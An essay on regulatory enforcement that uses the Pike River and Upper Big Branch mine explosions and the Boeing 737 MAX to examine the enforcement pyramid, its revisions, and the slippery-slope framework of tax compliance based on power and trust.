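An explosion at the new Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men on 19 November 2010. The country's Department of Labour had a written policy that looked much like an enforcement pyramid. An inspector would start with a written, negotiated agreement that set a completion date. If the company broke it, the inspector would ordinarily issue an improvement notice, which required a repair, or a prohibition notice, which stopped the dangerous work. Above these were infringement notices and prosecution, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine of $500,000. According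 to *What happened at Pike River* (2012), by the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, inspectors at the mine never went beyond negotiated agreements and left out the completion dates. One inspector, Michael Firmin, testified that a company might miss a date by a week, which "presents its own problems".

The mine's only exit apart from the main tunnel was a ladder up a ventilation shaft, which the men would have had to climb one at a time. Kevin Poynter, the inspector responsible for the mine from 2008, spent most of 2010 asking for a second exit that people could walk out through.

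| Date in 2010 | What the inspector did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Judged the shaft unsuitable for emergencies and asked for a plan and timetable for a walkout exit | Sent a list of actions four days later that did not mention a walkout exit |
| 12 August | Raised the matter again and recorded an agreement to build the exit as soon as possible | Produced no plan |
| 31 August | Asked for the plan and timetable by letter | Started hydro mining, which cuts coal with a jet of water, in September |
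| 2 November | Received a plan, found it unsatisfactory and resolved to discuss it | Proposed to finish the exit between June and September 2011 |

Even the proposed date was doubtful, because the company's memorandum of 29 October estimated that building a roadway to the site would take more than 50 weeks, until at least mid-October 2011.

Poynter had considered a notice in April, but he thought a court might overturn it because a person could technically climb out. The commission concluded that an effective regulator would probably have issued a prohibition notice in September, when hydro mining began without a usable second exit. The notice would have stopped that mining. It might have prevented the explosion as well as giving the miners a better way out, since experts thought the methane had most likely come from the void left by the hydro mining.

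Poynter also had an early warning that the company might not be candid. Methane caught fire several times in the tunnel in November 2008. He acted decisively at first, and the company agreed to stop using its cutting machine there. Then a former chief inspector told him that there had been ten ignitions in a fortnight, when Poynter had received reports of two. He asked for the missing information three times in five weeks. The production manager eventually replied that supervisors might have chosen not to report some of the ignitions, and Poynter closed the file in February 2009.

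After the explosion, the department commissioned a review from David Neal and the regulation scholar Neil Gunningham. They discussed a February 2010 accident in which a machine crushed a miner's foot. While investigating it, Poynter found that someone had disabled a safety lever on the machine with a cable tie, but he recommended no prosecution and the company got no written warning. Gunningham and Neal called his approach "entirely consistent with the precepts of responsive regulation". They also concluded that the inspectors had never needed to be firmer with the company, because it had never resisted them.

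The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy disagreed on both points. It found the lack of even a warning hard to understand, and it thought the company had resisted by promising improvements it didn't make. Gunningham and Neal had worked from the department's files and had no access to the company's managers, so they saw the company mostly as the inspectors had.

### Upper Big Branch

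Inspectors readily recorded violations at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. In 2009 they issued more than 500 citations and orders there, including orders to withdraw miners from parts of the mine. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners.

Congress had given the federal mine safety agency a stronger sanction for mines with a pattern of serious violations. Once the agency had designated a mine this way, it could require the mine to withdraw miners from any area where inspectors found another serious violation. But in 32 years the agency had never used it. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) looked into the process after the agency admitted that a computer error had kept Upper Big Branch off a list of mines with potential patterns of violations. The agency's own review later found that its district office had failed to refer eight violations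 that met the criteria for review as "flagrant". Because it lacked resources, the office had also skipped six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules.

Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010) reports that Joseph Main, who headed the agency, said the error had no effect on the disaster because the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65 percent without the warning. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if his figure was right, the mine would have looked like an enforcement success shortly before it exploded.

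Claims Journal (2010) reported that the company also contested two-thirds of its serious violations from the previous three years. A union safety director said that mining firms won penalty reductions averaging 47 percent after years of appeals. If a firm discounts the future by Scholz's factor of 0.8 a year, a $10,000 penalty cut by 47 percent and paid three years late costs it about $2,700 in present value, before legal fees. An agency can therefore cite a firm hundreds of times without giving it much reason to change.

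### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes let a firm do part of the checking itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long authorised Boeing employees to check parts of the company's aircraft designs on its behalf, including for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

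In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

Enforced self-regulation relies on the threat of prosecution to make a company's head of inspection report problems. The threat works only if the agency can find out about problems he does not report, and an agency that has delegated the checking because it lacks the engineers to do it may have no way to do that.

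### Does responsive regulation help deregulation?

The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte think such failures are more than bad luck. In *Transcending the deregulation debate* (Tombs and Whyte, 2013), they argue that responsive regulation can let deregulation gather momentum when governments combine it with risk-based enforcement, which concentrates inspections on the firms that seem most dangerous. Their evidence comes mainly from British workplace safety between 2000 and 2010. They had earlier described how vulnerable that regime was to "regulatory degradation" in *A Deadly Consensus* (Tombs and Whyte, 2010). In a magazine article, *Brown-nosing the rich* (Tombs and Whyte, 2010), they attacked the British government's assumption that most businesses are responsible and only a minority need watching.

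Risk-based enforcement can disable the pyramid even if all its sanctions remain, because inspectors can't respond to conduct they never see. If a supposedly responsible firm expects a visit once every ten years, then at Scholz's discount rate a penalty at the next visit counts only about 0.11 as much as the same penalty today, far below the 0.5 needed in his pollution example. A government can thus keep the language of persuasion and reserve powers while giving most firms little reason to fear those powers.

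Defenders of responsive regulation can reply that inspectors in regimes like Westray's and Pike River's persuaded without ever escalating, so those regimes weren't responsive. This is a correct reading of Ayres and Braithwaite, but it could also protect the theory from any evidence, because after every disaster somebody will be able to find a step the inspector should have taken and conclude that he wasn't following the theory.

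To avoid this, supporters have to decide what counts as responsive without looking at the outcome. An evaluator could read an inspector's file up to the day before the explosion and ask whether he checked by a stated date that each repair had been made, and took harsher action if it hadn't. The inspectors at Westray and Pike River fail this test. If an agency passed it for years and its mines were no safer than those of an agency that went straight to fines, that would count against the theory.

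Gunningham and Neal's review shows that experts may not agree on how to apply the test. If cooperation means being polite and answering emails, the inspectors at Pike River practised responsive regulation and it failed. If it means doing the work, they should have escalated by August 2010 at the latest. The second definition is better, because politeness takes a calculating firm almost no effort. But supporters of responsive regulation who adopt it must also stop claiming the successes of agencies that merely persuaded.

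Believers in deterrence can make a similar excuse for Upper Big Branch by arguing that the fines were too small and too late, and that the agency never used its most feared sanction. They too would need to specify beforehand how much punishment is enough.

The reply only partly answers Tombs and Whyte's charge, which concerns what governments do with the theory. A minister who wants fewer prosecutions can cite the wide base of the pyramid and ignore the top. Showing that the theory causes passivity is much harder, because officials who lack money or nerve may be passive anyway and later use the theory to justify it. Researchers could test whether agencies escalated less often over missed deadlines after they adopted responsive regulation. If they did, and missed deadlines became more common, Tombs and Whyte would have a strong case.

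### Other causes, and the mines that didn't explode

Pike River's inspectors were badly overstretched, with two men responsible for 969 mines, quarries and tunnels across the country. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy reported that, outside mining, New Zealand had only 145 safety inspectors, or 0.8 for every 10,000 employees. This workload explains why Poynter asked for three months of the mine's accident records but never reviewed the 41 pages he received the same day. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a prohibition notice, because he visited the mine about ten times in the last 17 months and already knew about the exit.

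Weak law is a more plausible excuse at Pike River than at Westray. Poynter and Firmin found the regulations on exits and ventilation hard to interpret. When the former chief inspector urged Poynter to stop work in 2008, Poynter decided he couldn't, because no rule prescribed a ventilation method. The commission thought he had misunderstood a rule that required all practicable steps to supply fresh air. Better legal advice might have helped, but so might more willingness to risk losing in court. A later investigation, quoted in Engineering News' *Pike River report assigns no blame*, said that a safety regulator should care more about reducing harm than about risks to its own reputation. In its closing submission to the Westray Mine Public Inquiry, Nova Scotia also listed its legislation among the shortcomings, but the inquiry found that inspectors had largely ignored the provisions that could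 have protected the miners, including the clear one about coal dust.

Both companies were in a hurry to sell coal. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* quotes the commission as blaming "the drive for coal production before the mine was ready". Production pressure explains the companies' conduct better than the inspectors'. It should also have made the inspectors trust the companies' promises less, because each week spent on a second exit or on stonedusting delayed income the company needed.

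Like Braithwaite's study of coal mine disasters, these inquiries cover only mines that exploded. Richard acknowledged that many of the incidents might have seemed trivial at the time. New Zealand had eight underground coal mines in early 2010. The commission accepted that the dealings it examined at Pike River were consistent with the department's policy, so the department presumably treated the other seven mines in much the same way.

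Their survival is also weak evidence in the inspectors' favour. Suppose that unenforced requests raise a mine's yearly chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Over ten years, eight mines would then suffer 0.4 explosions on average instead of 0.08. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so an agency can neglect its mines for a decade without an explosion, even though the danger is five times as great.

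### What a supervisor could have seen

The inspectors' files contained warnings well before the explosions. Each warning can have an innocent explanation, so a supervisor should treat it as a reason to ask questions.

| Sign in the agency's records | Where it appeared | What might excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector repeats a request and his response stays the same | Pike River's second exit | The company has finished part of the work |
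| Agreements have no completion date | Pike River | The date is in another document |
| The inspector closes a file while information is still missing | Pike River's methane ignitions | He obtained it by telephone |
| Managers know of every visit in advance | Westray and Pike River | The inspector needs particular staff or equipment to be there |
| Violations qualify for a stronger sanction but nobody refers them | Upper Big Branch | The evidence would not stand up in court |
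| Officials drop a worker's complaint or reveal his name | Westray | He agreed to be named |
| Someone alters the minutes | Westray | The original contained a mistake |

The first sign is the easiest to search for. A supervisor could list every hazard that an inspector has raised at least twice and check how the inspector responded each time. An inspector who only wrote another letter should have to explain what the company had done since the last one to deserve it. Under this rule, Poynter would have had to justify himself in August 2010, before hydro mining began.

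Either neglect or capture can produce the first five signs. An inspector with hundreds of sites may close files just to get through them. Gunningham and Neal considered whether Pike River's inspectors had been captured and decided that they had not. The last two signs suggest capture more strongly, because removing a complaint from the minutes takes effort and benefits the company. A supervisor could also compare how the same inspector treats other firms. Overwork does not easily explain why an inspector would set deadlines for small quarries but not for the largest employer in the district.

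However, a supervisor may share the inspector's habits. Poynter's manager approved the decision not to prosecute over the crushed foot. The royal commission therefore also looked outside the agency. It recommended that unions be able to appoint check inspectors with the power to close an unsafe mine (RNZ, 2012), which is a stronger form of tripartism than a seat at the inspector's closing meeting.

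## Changing the pyramid where its assumptions fail

Like the proposal for union check inspectors, several revisions of the pyramid rely on help from outside the regulator. The original pyramid works best when one agency has all the sanctions it needs, the firm understands what the agency is doing, and the public agrees that the offence is wrong, but often at least one of these conditions is missing.

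### When the state runs out of sanctions

Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky's *Smart Regulation* (1998) gave the pyramid three sides: one for the state's sanctions, one for those of trade associations and professional bodies, and one for companies' own controls. Baldwin and Black explain that a regulator who can't escalate any further on the state's side can move to one of the others.

Suppose a furniture factory keeps pouring solvent down a drain, and the law caps the fine at $500. The agency has already warned the factory and collected the fine, so its only remaining option is to close the factory. But the factory's largest customer buys $2 million of chairs a year and expects its suppliers to meet an environmental standard. The trade association can suspend the factory's membership, the insurer can raise its premium, and a campaign group can tell shoppers where the chairs come from. Once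 these organizations know about the solvent, the factory stands to lose far more than $500.

None of them has to help, though. The association depends on its members' fees, and the customer may care more about cheap chairs. Baldwin and Black add that coordinating several bodies takes time and information, and that worries about fairness may be even greater than with the original pyramid. If the customer cancels its contract because of a mistaken report, the factory has no court to appeal to.

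Some instruments also interfere with each other. Tradable pollution permits save money by letting firms settle among themselves who will cut emissions, so a rule that fixes each factory's emissions removes most of the benefit. Prosecution can also undermine advice. Baldwin and Black describe how Britain's environment and farming department, Defra, prosecuted farmers under a vague law on cultivating previously uncultivated land. Defra lost the cooperation of the National Farmers' Union over the bitter court cases, and its staff then found it hard to advise and educate farmers. Other combinations help, as when an agency that concentrates on the riskiest firms also uses some random inspections to find offenders it has overlooked.

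In 2006 Braithwaite adapted the pyramid for poor countries, where the agency may be too weak to escalate far on its own. In his version, called networked escalation, the regulator moves up the pyramid by recruiting more partners. A labour ministry with two inspectors might first talk to a clothing factory alone, then bring in a local union, and then approach the foreign brands that buy the clothes. Braithwaite hoped that contests between these groups would stop any of them from dominating, and that the prospect of escalation would push disputes back down to conversation. Baldwin and Black thought this might be too optimistic, because one interest may dominate anyway, or the partners may deadlock or lack good information about results. The ministry also needs partners who can withhold something the firm wants, which foreign brands can't do to a brick kiln that sells only to local builders.

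### When the agency can't see the violations

The pyramid tells an inspector what to do about a violation he has found. It is much less help with finding violations, or with judging whether the whole scheme works. Baldwin and Black's alternative, "really responsive regulation", asks regulators to respond to five things besides a firm's compliance:

- the firm's attitudes and culture
- the institutions around the regulator, including courts, budgets and other agencies
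- the ways in which different tools and strategies interact
- the performance of the regime itself
- changes in any of these.

They also divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting violations, developing rules and tools, applying them, assessing the results and modifying the approach. Their main example is sea fishing in England. They drew on a 2003 report by the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, and on their own 2005 study of Defra, which included 50 interviews with staff across seven fields.

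Detection was the hardest task. Boats moved around, catches could be landed in many places, and inspectors could check only a small proportion of vessels. The quota system therefore relied on fishermen's own reports, which often understated their landings. The auditors thought it impossible to determine how many violations went undetected. Some of the cheating was encouraged by the rules, which required crews to throw back any fish they caught above their quota. Fishermen thought it unnatural to discard good fish, and doing so did not save the fish, which were already dead. Even if inspectors persuaded every skipper to comply, the stock might be less well protected than the figures suggested.

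Developing the right tools can matter as much as choosing when to use them. Baldwin and Black counted more than 40 enforcement tools in Britain, the United States and Australia, but few agencies have a full set. English fisheries officials lacked some tools that other countries used, such as observers on boats. Defra later extended satellite surveillance and made larger vessels land their catches at designated ports, which reduced the number of places inspectors had to watch.

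The inspectorate shared the work of applying the tools with 12 local committees, a Royal Navy squadron and a private company that flew surveillance missions. The auditors found confusion about who did what, and some duplicate inspections. Tit-for-tat is difficult in these conditions. If one body forgives a skipper and another prosecutes him the next week, he can't tell whether cooperating will help him. Baldwin and Black call such mixed messages "white noise".

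Assessment was also weak. Fish stocks rise and fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement, and inspection districts recorded violations inconsistently. Defra instead relied on measures such as the probability of inspection, which track inspectors' effort but not whether it protects fish.

The last task, modification, may mean replacing the rules instead of enforcing them better. Baldwin and Black consider giving fishermen quotas they can sell, as New Zealand and Iceland do. Fishermen there were reportedly more willing to inform on cheats, perhaps because overfishing threatened an asset they owned. But Defra would have needed staff to check the permits, and a badly chosen prosecution could have discouraged the fishermen from policing each other.

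It is doubtful that all this still guides an inspector. Baldwin and Black set out their questions in a grid of 30 boxes, seven of which begin with the question of whether objectives are clear. They expected critics to call the approach too eclectic because it describes about seven styles of enforcement without recommending one. They answer that the best mix depends on the setting, and that their framework helps a regulator choose that mix and consider whether to abandon the current strategy.

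That answer is fair for the head of an agency, but an inspector who finds illegal cod on a quay can't work through 30 boxes. The agency could work through them once a year and then give inspectors a page of instructions, which might well still take the form of a pyramid. The fisheries case is also limited evidence for the framework, because the auditors had identified many of the problems years earlier without it.

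Baldwin and Black's attention to attitudes exposes a fault in the order of the pyramid's sanctions. Some firms shrug off bad publicity, while others fear it more than a fine, so the same move may be a step up for one firm and a step down for another. Braithwaite had already partly allowed for differences between firms. In his later version, the regulator still starts by negotiating, but then uses deterrence on calculating firms and takes away the licences of incompetent or irrational ones. This is harsher than Kagan and Scholz's advice to treat incompetent firms as clients, and it brings back all the difficulties of diagnosing which kind of firm the regulator is dealing with.

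### When business doesn't think the offence is wrong

In the 1990s the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission used firms' fear of publicity against cartels, groups of competing firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. The fines were too small to deter them. Christine Parker studied four of the commission's most successful cases in *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006). In one, a fire protection cartel had raised prices by 5 to 15 percent for 15 years in an industry worth A$50 million a year. By that estimate, customers overpaid by between A$35 million and A$110 million, and the cartel's profits were more than 50 times the penalties.

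The commission made up for weak fines by making the process unpleasant. Its case against the freight company TNT produced at least one story a week in the *Australian Financial Review*, and a company insider told Parker that the distraction to managers cost far more than the lawyers did. TNT's chief executive eventually settled in a single afternoon, without lawyers present. The commission first suggested A$23 million and accepted A$6 million. It also pursued individual managers, usually required firms to set up compliance programmes, and got trade associations to educate their members.

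A regulator can escape the deterrence trap by adding shame and inconvenience to a modest fine, but Parker argues that it then falls into another trap. If business and politicians don't regard the offence as seriously wrong, firms will see the moral pressure as unfair. They may become less willing to comply in the long run, and large ones will lobby the government to weaken the regulator or replace its leaders. A regulator that foresees this will probably enforce the law softly and achieve little. TNT's response gives some idea of the problem. The company paid, but said publicly that it had withdrawn its defence "purely for commercial reasons" and accepted no guilt.

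Parker holds that only political support from outside can get the regulator out of this trap. Her evidence comes from one agency and one kind of offence, although she reasonably points out that problems in the agency's most admired cases are likely to be worse elsewhere. Her own interviews suggest that opinion can change. Managers and lawyers described a generational shift against price-fixing, and big business acquiesced when an official review recommended making cartels a crime. Years of publicity probably contributed to this.

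The commission's chairman, Allan Fels, was also a divisive figure. Parker and Nielsen argue in *The Fels Effect* that opinions of him rested on two opposed, one-dimensional theories, one favouring conflict and deterrence and the other cooperation. A regulator following the pyramid needs both deterrence and cooperation, so it is likely to disappoint people who hold either theory.

Changing the law does not guarantee moral support. Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement?* reports that after Australia introduced criminal penalties for cartels, University of Melbourne researchers questioned whether the penalties would work as a deterrent or a moral inducement. A regulator in Parker's trap might do better to draw attention to the victims first. One commission official said many witnesses in the freight case would have been clients complaining that the company had "screwed"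 them. Voters who see a cartel as theft from its customers are more likely to defend the agency against lobbying.

### When the law and local morality disagree

In *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement*, Stig Gezelius names three ways the law should match local morality for tit-for-tat to have the best chance of working: people support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and blame the same conduct that it punishes.

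A skipper may fail to match on the third point alone. He supports quotas and respects the government, but one night he accidentally catches more cod than he is allowed. If he lands the fish, the law treats him as an offender. His neighbours blame only people who overfish on purpose, so they will see a fine as punishment for bad luck. An inspector who escalates after the second such catch may believe he is responding to defiance, while the neighbours think he is picking on an honest man.

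Gezelius calls a regulator's lasting capacity to prevent such mismatches embeddedness. It requires more competent inspectors, who have to know what people in the harbour think as well as what the regulations require. His argument builds on fieldwork in fishing communities in Norway, Canada and South Africa, which he and Hauck compared in *Toward a Theory of Compliance in State-Regulated Livelihoods*. They identified deterrence, support for a law's content and the authority of the legislator as separate motives for compliance. His hypothesis about tit-for-tat is not a reason to always follow local opinion. If a regulator had waited for American nursing home staff to turn against restraints, residents would have been left tied up for years.

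An agency can still use the three conditions to choose a remedy. If people object to what the rule requires, the agency should consider changing it. If they reject the legislator, a respected local body may have to persuade them. If they disagree only about blame, a fisheries agency, for example, could let skippers hand over accidental catches without a penalty, as long as they gain nothing from them.

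### What the popular version left out

The pyramid's popularity may have made such problems harder to notice. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that inspectors and other practitioners liked it because it endorsed, in theory, the professional autonomy they wanted. Scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation, which suited a period when governments preferred to treat business regulation as a technical rather than a political matter. He argues that this popularity led writers to reduce Ayres and Braithwaite's theory to the pyramid and neglect the theory's larger questions about how to regulate a capitalist economy.

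Mascini's account doesn't count against the pyramid as a method, since an idea can be popular for poor reasons and still be right. But it helps to explain why agencies adopted the diagram more readily than tripartism, which would have made them share power with unions and consumer groups. Really responsive regulation doesn't obviously solve this problem, because an agency could work through Baldwin and Black's grid conscientiously without asking who should set its objectives.

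One neglected question is whether cooperation should count for so much. The legal scholar Karen Yeung objected that, under the pyramid, a firm that causes widespread harm may escape lightly by cooperating, while a firm that disputes a minor breach meets severe sanctions. An agency could meet much of this objection by setting a minimum and a maximum response for each class of violation and letting the firm's conduct determine the response within that range. Baldwin and Black warn that such guidelines can bind officials too rigidly, and that officials may use them to settle important policies with little democratic scrutiny. Publishing a draft for comment would reduce the second danger.

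### When the top sanction is violent

Braithwaite himself found a case in which a more fearsome peak makes the rest of the pyramid work worse. He treats responsive regulation as a general theory of how people steer events, so it covers citizens resisting a government as well as governments regulating firms. The theory implies that a protest movement benefits from being able to escalate to armed struggle. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, he accepts that research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues contradicts this. They found that nonviolent resistance succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, and that nonviolent movements with a violent wing did worse than those that maintained nonviolent discipline.

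The comparison probably overstates how much violence harms a movement's chances, because movements facing the most brutal governments may be likelier both to take up arms and to lose. Braithwaite nevertheless thought the evidence was strong enough to refute the "benign big gun" as a general theory. Drawing on Nelson Mandela's struggle against apartheid, he argued for using violence very sparingly without renouncing it, and he declined to rule out even extrajudicial assassination as a last resort.

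The evidence from armed rebellions weakens the assumption that adding a more severe sanction always increases cooperation lower down the pyramid, though an agency whose harshest sanction is revoking a licence can't infer much from it. Braithwaite (2018), writing about crime, recommends "minimal sufficiency", meaning just enough of the right kinds of deterrence and shame. He distinguishes this from using as little as possible, because a society that attaches hardly any shame to violence will have a lot of violence. The principle doesn't specify how much is enough, which is difficult for an agency to judge.

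### Choosing a revision

An agency with several of these problems should probably deal with detection first, because it can't respond sensibly to conduct it doesn't know about.

| What has gone wrong | What to change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has no usable sanction left | Escalate through trade bodies, customers or insurers | They may refuse to help, or punish too harshly |
| The state is too weak to act alone | Recruit more partners at each step | One partner may dominate |
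| Most violations go unseen, or compliance doesn't achieve the rule's aim | Review detection, tools and the rule itself | The review may produce nothing an inspector can use |
| Several agencies send different messages | Agree who responds to which violation | A merger may preserve the old confusion |
| Business and politicians don't think the offence is wrong | Build political support, starting with the victims | It may take many years |
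| Local people blame different conduct from the law | Change the rule or the way inspectors assign blame | Local morality may tolerate serious harm |
| Penalties bear little relation to harm | Set a minimum and maximum for each class of violation | Inspectors may lose the discretion they need |
| The top sanction is violent | Stop relying on the threat of it to produce cooperation | Opponents may doubt the regulator's resolve |

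## Balancing power and trust in tax collection

Undeclared income usually leaves nothing for an inspector to see, so a tax authority depends heavily on what people choose to report. In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled how a purely calculating taxpayer would fill in a tax return, treating it as an investment decision. Declared income is like a safe asset, because the taxpayer knows exactly what he will keep, while hidden income is like a risky asset that returns more if he goes undetected and less if he is caught.

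Suppose a self-employed plumber owes tax at 30 percent of his income. If the tax office catches him hiding income, he must pay the tax on it plus a penalty of the same size. Each hidden dollar saves him 30 cents if he gets away with it and costs him an extra 30 cents if he doesn't. If he cares only about the average result, he will hide all his income if the chance of detection is below one half.

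Let *p* be the probability of detection and *λ* the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax. The expected gain from evading a dollar of tax is 1 − *p* − *pλ* dollars, so evasion pays whenever *p* is below 1/(1 + *λ*). *Why do people pay taxes?* (Dhami, 2007) gives realistic audit probabilities of 1 to 3 percent and penalty rates of 0.5 to 2. Even at the top of both ranges, the expected gain is 91 cents per dollar evaded, and the probability of detection would have to be about eleven times as high to remove it.

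Ordinary caution doesn't explain why people pay, either. If the chance of detection is 2 percent, hiding everything leaves the plumber with $50,000 in 98 cases out of 100 and $20,000 in the other two. If he is cautious enough to dislike halving his income as much as he would like doubling it, he should find this gamble as attractive as a guaranteed $49,000, compared with the $35,000 he keeps by being honest.

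Yet most people pay most of what they owe. Either the chance of detection is much higher than the audit rate, or people have reasons for paying that the calculation leaves out. Allingham and Sandmo admitted that critics might fault them for neglecting motives other than money, such as people's concern for their reputation in the community.

### What the tax office already knows

For wages, the chance of detection is much higher than the audit rate. Employers normally report wages to the tax office, a practice economists call third-party reporting, so a clerk who leaves her salary off her return can expect a computer to find the discrepancy even if no one audits her.

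In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied the effect of audits and audit threats on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

The abstract of the working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports an evasion rate of 0.3 percent for income that third parties had reported and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties had reported 95 percent of all income. These figures imply that about 2 percent of income escaped tax, and that almost nine-tenths of this came from the 5 percent of income that third parties had not reported.

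Past audits and letters threatening an audit both led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit. Kleven and colleagues (2010) argue that a model of a calculating taxpayer can explain all these results once it distinguishes self-reported income from income reported by third parties. A summary by the NBER, the American research organization that issued the working paper, also attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat (*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, 2010).

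That explanation seems right for wages, although reporting also helps honest people who would otherwise copy a figure wrongly. It explains less about self-reported income. Danes declared roughly 63 percent of the self-reported income that auditors could establish, and the true share was presumably lower, since auditors miss some income. Some of this income would have left traces in invoices or bank records, but a purely calculating plumber who faced an audit rate of a few percent would still declare hardly any of it. Duty or trust, which the experiment did not measure, probably accounts for some of the remaining honesty.

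### The slope between power and trust

Kirchler and colleagues designed their slippery-slope framework to explain tax compliance through both the authority's power and people's trust in it. They draw it as a surface above a square floor, with power along one side and trust along the adjacent side. The height of the surface is the level of compliance. In the corner where power and trust are both low, people keep whatever they can, and compliance is lowest.

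In the slippery-slope model, a tax authority with little power and little trust can raise compliance by increasing either. When taxpayers don't trust the authority, compliance rises with its power, because they make roughly the calculation that Allingham and Sandmo described. When the authority is weak, compliance rises with trust. Each further increase in power or trust raises compliance by less than the one before. Compliance can become high either way, but it is enforced when it comes from power and voluntary when it comes from trust.

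Power and trust each raise compliance most when the other is low. Kirchler and colleagues give no equation, but a simple one illustrates this: compliance = 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *T*), where power *P* and trust *T* range from 0 to 1. If power is 0.2, raising trust from 0.2 to 0.5 raises compliance from 0.36 to 0.60. If power is 0.9, the same rise in trust raises compliance only from 0.92 to 0.95.

However, a tax authority can seldom change either power or trust without affecting the other. Frequent or inquisitorial audits may lead honest taxpayers to think the authority suspects them. Suppose that trust is 0.5 and an audit campaign raises power from 0.2 to 0.5. Compliance should rise from 0.60 to 0.75. But if the campaign also reduces trust to 0.2, compliance stays at 0.60, and the authority has paid for the audits without raising compliance.

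Power can also build trust, because honest taxpayers like to see cheats caught. Kirchler and colleagues cite Marcelo Bergman's comparison of Chile and Argentina, which linked credible sanctions under an accepted authority to higher trust and compliance. In *Tax Compliance by Trust and Power of Authorities*, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2010) add that people may doubt the efficiency of a tax office that never audits anyone. Trust also increases power, because people who trust the office are more willing to help its officers and report evasion.

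These effects tend to settle into one of two climates. In an antagonistic climate, officials and taxpayers behave like cops and robbers. In a synergistic climate, officials treat taxpayers as clients. They might phone a taxpayer about an error in her return before assuming it was deliberate, and she is less likely to wonder what she could get away with. A country can move from an antagonistic climate to a synergistic one, but Kirchler and colleagues think this is much harder than the reverse, because trust is easier to lose than to gain. In their account, high compliance is stable only at maximum power or maximum trust, and no real authority has either.

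The framework also explains why taxpayers' motives matter to an authority even when willing and enforced compliance bring in the same revenue. Audits are expensive and work only against illegal evasion. A resentful taxpayer with a good accountant can still reduce his bill through legal means that lawmakers never intended, which Kirchler and colleagues consider a far greater problem than evasion.

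But the framework can explain too many results. Researchers can attribute a rise in compliance after an audit campaign to power or to increased trust among honest taxpayers, and a fall to damaged trust. To make a testable prediction, they have to measure trust beforehand and say which kinds of audit will damage it. Later versions of the framework separate coercive power from legitimate power to try to make this possible.

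### Two kinds of taxpayer

Prinz, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2014), in *The slippery slope framework on tax compliance*, turned the framework into a mathematical model. They divided taxpayers into compliance-minded and evasion-minded groups and gave each a reaction function, a formula for how its compliance responds to the authority's coercion and persuasion. In the model, the two groups' reactions together produce the slope, and the authority needs both coercion and persuasion.

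The effect of tougher audits depends on the mix of taxpayers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that tougher audits raise compliance among evasion-minded people from 40 to 60 percent, but lower it among compliance-minded people, who feel insulted, from 95 to 90 percent. Overall compliance then rises from 78.5 to 81 percent in a country where 70 percent of taxpayers are compliance-minded, but falls from 89.5 to 87 percent where 90 percent are. With these numbers, tougher audits raise overall compliance only if fewer than 80 percent of taxpayers are compliance-minded.

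Prinz and colleagues found that coercion and persuasion may be substitutes, so that more of one reduces the need for the other, or complements, so that each makes the other more effective. The parameters of the reaction functions determine which. These functions make the assumptions clearer than the original diagram did, but the model is compatible with either result until someone estimates the parameters for a real population. They also identified the behaviour of fellow citizens as a crucial influence. If the insulted taxpayers in the second country start to evade and their neighbours notice, the fall could be larger than 2.5 points.

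### Testing the framework with questionnaires

*Testing the "slippery slope framework" among self-employed taxpayers* (Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2015) used a survey from June 2008. A market research institute invited 1,729 self-employed Austrians, and 476 gave usable answers. The survey measured trust with one statement, that the tax office is trustworthy, and power with another, that it has extensive means to force people to be honest.

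People with more trust reported more voluntary compliance. The standardized coefficient was about 0.40, so a person one standard deviation higher in trust was, on average, about 0.40 standard deviations higher in voluntary compliance. The coefficient for power was about 0.26 for enforced compliance and practically zero for voluntary compliance. Trust and power did not strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Together with demographic characteristics, they accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in voluntary compliance and 9 percent in enforced compliance.

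Trust and power each had a coefficient of 0.21 for overall compliance, but this adds little because Kogler and colleagues measured overall compliance by averaging people's scores for the two motives. On their seven-point scales, someone who pays in full out of duty and has no fear of an audit would score 7 and 1, for an average of 4. Someone moderately motivated by both would also average 4, but may pay much less.

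In the survey, people who thought the tax office's procedures were fair reported more voluntary compliance, but the coefficient for perceived fairness dropped from 0.32 to 0.10 once the analysis accounted for trust. The drop is consistent with fair procedures increasing compliance by increasing trust, although people who already trust a tax office may also be more likely to see its procedures as fair.

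An experiment can deal with that problem by changing trust and power directly. Researchers in Austria, Hungary, Romania and Russia asked students to imagine running a business in a fictitious country called Varosia. In 2013 they reported that both trust and power mattered for tax compliance and that they found no interaction between the two. *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) extended the same design to 14,509 students, including about 1,300 from the original four countries.

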